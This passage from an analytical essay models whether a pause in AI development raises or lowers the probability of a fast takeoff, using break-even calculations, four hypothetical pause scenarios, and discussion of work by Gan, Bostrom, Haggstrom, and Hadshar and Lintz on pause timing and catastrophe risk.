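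The growth equation gives a rough idea of the effect when research is fully automated. Suppose a three-year pause stops all research and training from the day research becomes fully automated. When the pause ends, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to the chips. The table uses the slower version of the earlier example, with an *r* of 1.39 and a λ of 0.7, and keeps the stock of chips fixed after the pause. The last column gives the time until the equation reaches infinity, though some other limit would have ended the acceleration by then.

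| Chips, compared with the start of the pause | Starting pace, compared with no extra chips | Months until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Same number (production stopped) | 1 | 36 |
| 2.7 times (spending fell by half) | 2.0 | 18 |
| 4.5 times (spending stayed flat) | 2.8 | 12 |
| 36 times (production kept its pace) | 12 | 3 |

The last row is unrealistic, because a single large training run can take three months. But the middle rows still matter, because three years of flat spending on chips is enough to shorten the takeoff in the example from three years to about one. The shortage of compute for experiments would also slow progress less than in an ordinary takeoff, since the chips for experiments would have multiplied along with the workforce. So a late pause that lets chips accumulate and then ends abruptly could turn a moderate takeoff into a fast one, if *r* is above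 1. Stopping chip production as well would remove most of this effect.

A late pause is also harder to maintain, because better algorithms weaken even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute, as Gloor notes. If automated researchers are allowed to keep working on algorithms, part of the takeoff could happen during the pause. A late pause would therefore have to restrict automated research as well as training.

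The situation in 2026 is between these two cases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the strongest models are now at or near that point. But in Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can only about double research output while AI's share of the tasks stays as small as it is now. If a pause began now and kept that share from growing, extra chips alone couldn't start a takeoff on the day the pause ended.

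Catch-up after a pause could still carry AI past expert level. Suppose a pause starts when AI is two years of ordinary progress short of that level. If the first year after the pause brings four years' worth of progress, AI matches expert researchers after six months and gains another two years' worth in the next six. The backlog then makes part of the takeoff fast, whatever the value of *r*. If the first year brings only two years' worth, AI reaches expert level at the end of it. By then developers have used half of the backlog, and the rest speeds up the takeoff less, although they still have more chips for automated researchers than before the pause.

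## Calculating whether a pause raises or lowers the probability

A pause changes both factors in the probability of a fast takeoff. It usually lowers the arrival probability, *a*, because it leaves less time before 2046 for AI to reach expert level at research. But it may raise the speed probability, *f*, because chips and ideas accumulate during the pause.

### The break-even rule

Let a₀ and f₀ be the values without a pause, and a₁ and f₁ the values with one. The pause raises the total probability if a₁ × f₁ is greater than a₀ × f₀. Dividing both sides by a₁ × f₀ gives:

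f₁ / f₀ > a₀ / a₁

So a pause raises the total probability, *a* × *f*, only if *f* rises by a larger factor than *a* falls. Suppose a pause lowers *a* from 0.60 to 0.45, a factor of 1.33. If *f* starts at 0.30, it must then rise above 0.40. The total falls from 18% to about 16% if *f* rises only to 0.35, and increases to about 20% if *f* rises to 0.45.

Because *f* can't exceed 1, anyone in this example who already puts it above 0.75 must conclude that the pause lowers the total, no matter how many chips accumulate. The people most certain that a takeoff would be fast therefore have the least reason to fear that a pause would make one more likely.

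The average *f* can also rise without any takeoff getting faster. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, takeoff is likely to be slower if full automation of AI research comes as late as 2045 than if it comes sooner. Suppose early arrivals have a probability of 0.50 and an *f* of 0.20, and late ones have a probability of 0.30 and an *f* of 0.12. The total probability of a fast takeoff is then 13.6%, and the average *f* is 0.17. If a pause moves a third of the late-arrival probability past the deadline, the average *f* rises to about 0.18, but the total falls to 12.4%.

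### How much a delay lowers *a*

The earlier estimates of *a* give the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 and by the end of 2045. The effect of a delay also depends on how the chance is spread between those dates, so the table assumes it is the same each year from 2033 to 2045. It also assumes that a pause starting in early 2027 delays every possible arrival date by the same amount. The table shows how much *f* must rise to cancel out the fall in *a*.

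| Delay to arrival | Sceptical inputs | Middle inputs | Short-timeline inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 years | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 years | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| 10 years | 54% | 34% | 18% |

With the middle inputs, for example, a ten-year delay lowers *a* from 0.80 to 0.60. A short delay lowers *a* only slightly because the window is long, so even a slight increase in *f* can outweigh it. With a long delay, *f* can increase much more before the pause raises the probability.

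The next table shows results for four hypothetical pauses, using the middle inputs and the one-year limit for a fast takeoff. Without a pause, *f* is 0.17 and the total is about 14%.

| Pause | *a* afterwards | Total if *f* stays at 0.17 | *f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year cap on training, chips accumulate | 0.77 | 13% | 0.18 |
| Ten-year halt to training, research and chip production | 0.60 | 10% | 0.23 |
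| Five-year ban on frontier language models, other methods free | 0.72 | 12% | 0.19 |
| Five-year pause after AI matches expert researchers | 0.72 | 12%, counting only active time | 0.19 |

### Case 1: a short pause while chips accumulate

The three-year cap delays arrival by about two years, because developers make up about a year once it ends. The extra speed affects only takeoffs that begin before developers have used the rest of the backlog. If those account for a third of all arrivals, *f* for that third must exceed about 0.19 for the total probability to rise. If it reaches 0.30, the total is about 16%.

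Whether a pause raises or lowers the probability therefore depends on whether developers can quickly turn the backlog into more capable AI. If regulators raise the cap gradually, or engineers need years to relearn how to train large models, the total falls to 13%. Either way, the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the 14%.

### Case 2: a long pause that also covers chips and research

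A ten-year halt can lower the total by more, and little accumulates if governments enforce it fully. The result depends on whether they can. If research continued in secret and made algorithms only 1.5 times as efficient each year, they would be about 58 times as efficient after ten years. That could plausibly raise *f* from 0.17 to above 0.23.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could keep such an agreement. In the main example, the second country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret project could catch up in 5.7 months. As catching up gets faster, the other side has less time to respond, so the countries must pay for closer monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, that monitoring costs at least one country more than the agreement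 is worth to it.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement wouldn't work even at the start. Gan's numbers are assumptions about a scenario, so they don't predict when a real treaty would fail. They still give a reason to include chips in a long pause, because without growth in compute, the time available to respond wouldn't shrink this way.

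A long pause could also delay AI by more than its stated length, for example if governments kept renewing it or the industry had to rebuild its factories and workforce. That would lower *a* further.

### Case 3: a leaky pause that moves work to other methods

In the middle estimate, a new method has a 15% chance of reaching expert level first. If it does, the chance of a fast takeoff is 33%, compared with 14% for language models. A ban on language models could therefore raise the average *f* by making a new method more likely to arrive first.

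If the ban lowers the total chance of arrival to 0.72, the new method's share of that chance must rise from 0.15 to about 0.21 for the chance of a fast takeoff to stay the same. If the share doubles to 0.30, the chance of a fast takeoff is about 16%. If the share falls to 0.10 because investors leave the field, the chance is about 12%. Whether the ban raises or lowers the chance depends on whether rival researchers gain more from extra colleagues and cheaper chips than they lose in funding and AI assistance.

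If Byrnes is right that language models will never reach expert level, banning them would not directly prevent a fast takeoff. Under the assumptions that gave about a 70% chance of a fast takeoff by his route, the ban raises that chance by 4.5 percentage points for each year it brings the new method forward, and lowers it by the same amount for each year it delays the method. His view is unusual. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

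### Case 4: a pause after research is automated

According to Gan, Plan A has an agreement in 2029, a pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and a restart in 2040. If the length of a takeoff includes the pause, this one lasts more than five years and can't be fast, however quickly AI improves after 2040. But that result comes entirely from the definition. Someone worried about how little time people would have to react to each new system should exclude the pause.

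*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the two counts can differ. Its model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period starts and ends earlier than a takeoff as defined here. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

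In the model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end by only 5.2 months. The table applies the same formula to longer pauses.

| Pause at the start | Total length, months | Active time, months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| 12 months | 23.2 | 11.2 |
| 24 months | 30.5 | 6.5 |
| 60 months | 61 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes compute grows about 1,000-fold in five years. At the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about 390-fold, so the active time would be longer. If the agreement froze the stock of chips instead, the active time would stay at 18 months.

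Whether a pause raises or lowers the probability therefore depends on whether paused time counts toward the length of a takeoff and whether chips accumulate during the pause. If only active time counts, *a* still falls to 0.72, because a takeoff that stops for five years must begin by the end of 2040 to finish in time. But *f* has to rise by only 12% to offset this, and several years of new chips could easily cause that rise.

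### Moving the deadline

Part of the apparent benefit of any pause comes from the 2046 deadline. The next table shows the effect of a ten-year delay with later deadlines, assuming the yearly chance of arrival stays constant after 2032.

| Takeoff by the end of | *a* without a pause | *a* with a ten-year delay | Rise in *f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 34% |
| 2056 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 13% |
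| 2066 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6% |

With *f* fixed at 0.17, the delay lowers the chance of a fast takeoff by 2046 by about 3.5 percentage points. By 2066, the reduction is only about 0.9 points, because most of the takeoffs delayed past 2046 happen in the next twenty years. If AI will eventually reach expert level, a pause makes a fast takeoff less likely in the long run only if it lowers *f*. A permanent ban is different because it would prevent AI from reaching expert level instead of delaying it.

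Delaying a fast takeoff may still be worthwhile. One in 2055 could be less dangerous than one in 2045 if people used the extra ten years to learn how to control superintelligent systems.

### Probability and harm

A pause could make a fast takeoff more likely and still reduce the danger from AI. To see how, suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and a slower one has a 20% chance. These are illustrative figures. With *a* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.17, the chance of catastrophe is:

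0.80 × (0.17 × 0.50 + 0.83 × 0.20) = 20%

Suppose a short pause lowers *a* to 0.77 and raises *f* to 0.21. The chance of a fast takeoff rises from 14% to 16%, but the chance of catastrophe stays at about 20%. If safety work during the pause also cuts both catastrophe risks by a fifth, to 40% and 16%, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 16%.

Gan treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In the full-speed scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. One alternative is for a developer to use all its compute for safety research for 12 months, then improve its models at the pace it would have followed without the pause. Compute has quadrupled by then, so keeping that pace takes an eighth of the developer's compute instead of half. If the other seven-eighths also goes to safety research, the chance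 of catastrophe falls to 2%.

This policy avoids an overhang, because the developer uses the extra chips for safety research instead of for catching up. But the 2% depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Customers would also receive no service for 30 months, so few companies would choose this policy voluntarily.

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe in the same model by 4.7 percentage points, because developers then move through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the world spends the pause with a more dangerous AI model.

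The benefit of moving faster depends on the questionable assumption that the danger of improving a model rises only in proportion to the speed of improvement. People fear a fast takeoff mainly because they might not notice or correct mistakes in time, which would make the danger rise faster than the speed does. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case.

Better safety methods could also lead developers to take more risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

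### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 62 million people die each year, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths.

His simplest model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

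Waiting can be better than launching immediately if safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* here be the chance of catastrophe today, *s* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is:

(1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

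| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. This period might last weeks or months, followed by about another year of fairly fast progress. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

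He is much more cautious about real pauses. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Work could move to less careful countries or military projects, chips and algorithms could accumulate, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up, though that lead may be only a few months.

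These models don't show whether a pause raises or lowers the chance of a fast takeoff. They assume a decision-maker can choose the launch date, and they include an overhang only as a possible side effect. A late pause while chips accumulate could shorten the active part of the takeoff, as in case 4, and offset some of the safety gains.

### Objections to Bostrom's standard

The main objection is that the analysis counts only people alive today and, as Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead!*, leaves out concern for future generations. Including them could reverse the result, because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom himself argued in earlier work that very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective if they reduced the risk of extinction.

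Haggstrom also objects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though this is his guess rather than a survey result. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and says Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter expects others to quote the paper that way. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't argue that his standard is correct, but he thinks it could be part of a more complex moral view and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as research, but it also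 means nobody should use its waiting times as policy advice without adding what it leaves out.

### The case for short timelines and a slow takeoff

Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon followed by a slow takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstruct the argument without fully endorsing it:

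1. A slow takeoff is safer because safety work and governments have time to keep up.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because there are fewer spare chips and fewer leading companies to coordinate.
3. Time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, for example by using each generation of AI to help align the next.

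They accept that a late arrival followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which is weaker now than in 2023. Hadshar and Lintz wrote that all the leading companies were Western, but Chinese companies may now be less than a year behind. As Gloor argued, a takeoff in the next few years could also have a large overhang.

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objects that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They can more easily make AGI arrive sooner. If they do that and the takeoff is still fast, they have lost preparation time and gained nothing.

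We can test the third premise on the example from case 4. A 12-month pause shortened the active takeoff from 18 months to 11.2, so it gave up 6.8 months of active takeoff for 12 months of waiting. That is a good trade unless a month of active takeoff is more than about 1.8 times as valuable for alignment research as a month of the pause. Another commenter guesses that time during a takeoff is ten times as valuable as time beforehand, which would make an early pause on these terms a bad trade. The case for a late pause is stronger, since researchers would already have a powerful system to study during it.

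The break-even rule also applies to speeding up. With the middle inputs, bringing every arrival forward by three years raises *a* from 0.80 to about 0.84, so *f* would have to fall by about 5% to keep the chance of a fast takeoff by 2046 from rising. But if companies reach AGI sooner by building more chips, the extra computing power would also be available for a takeoff, which could raise *f* instead.
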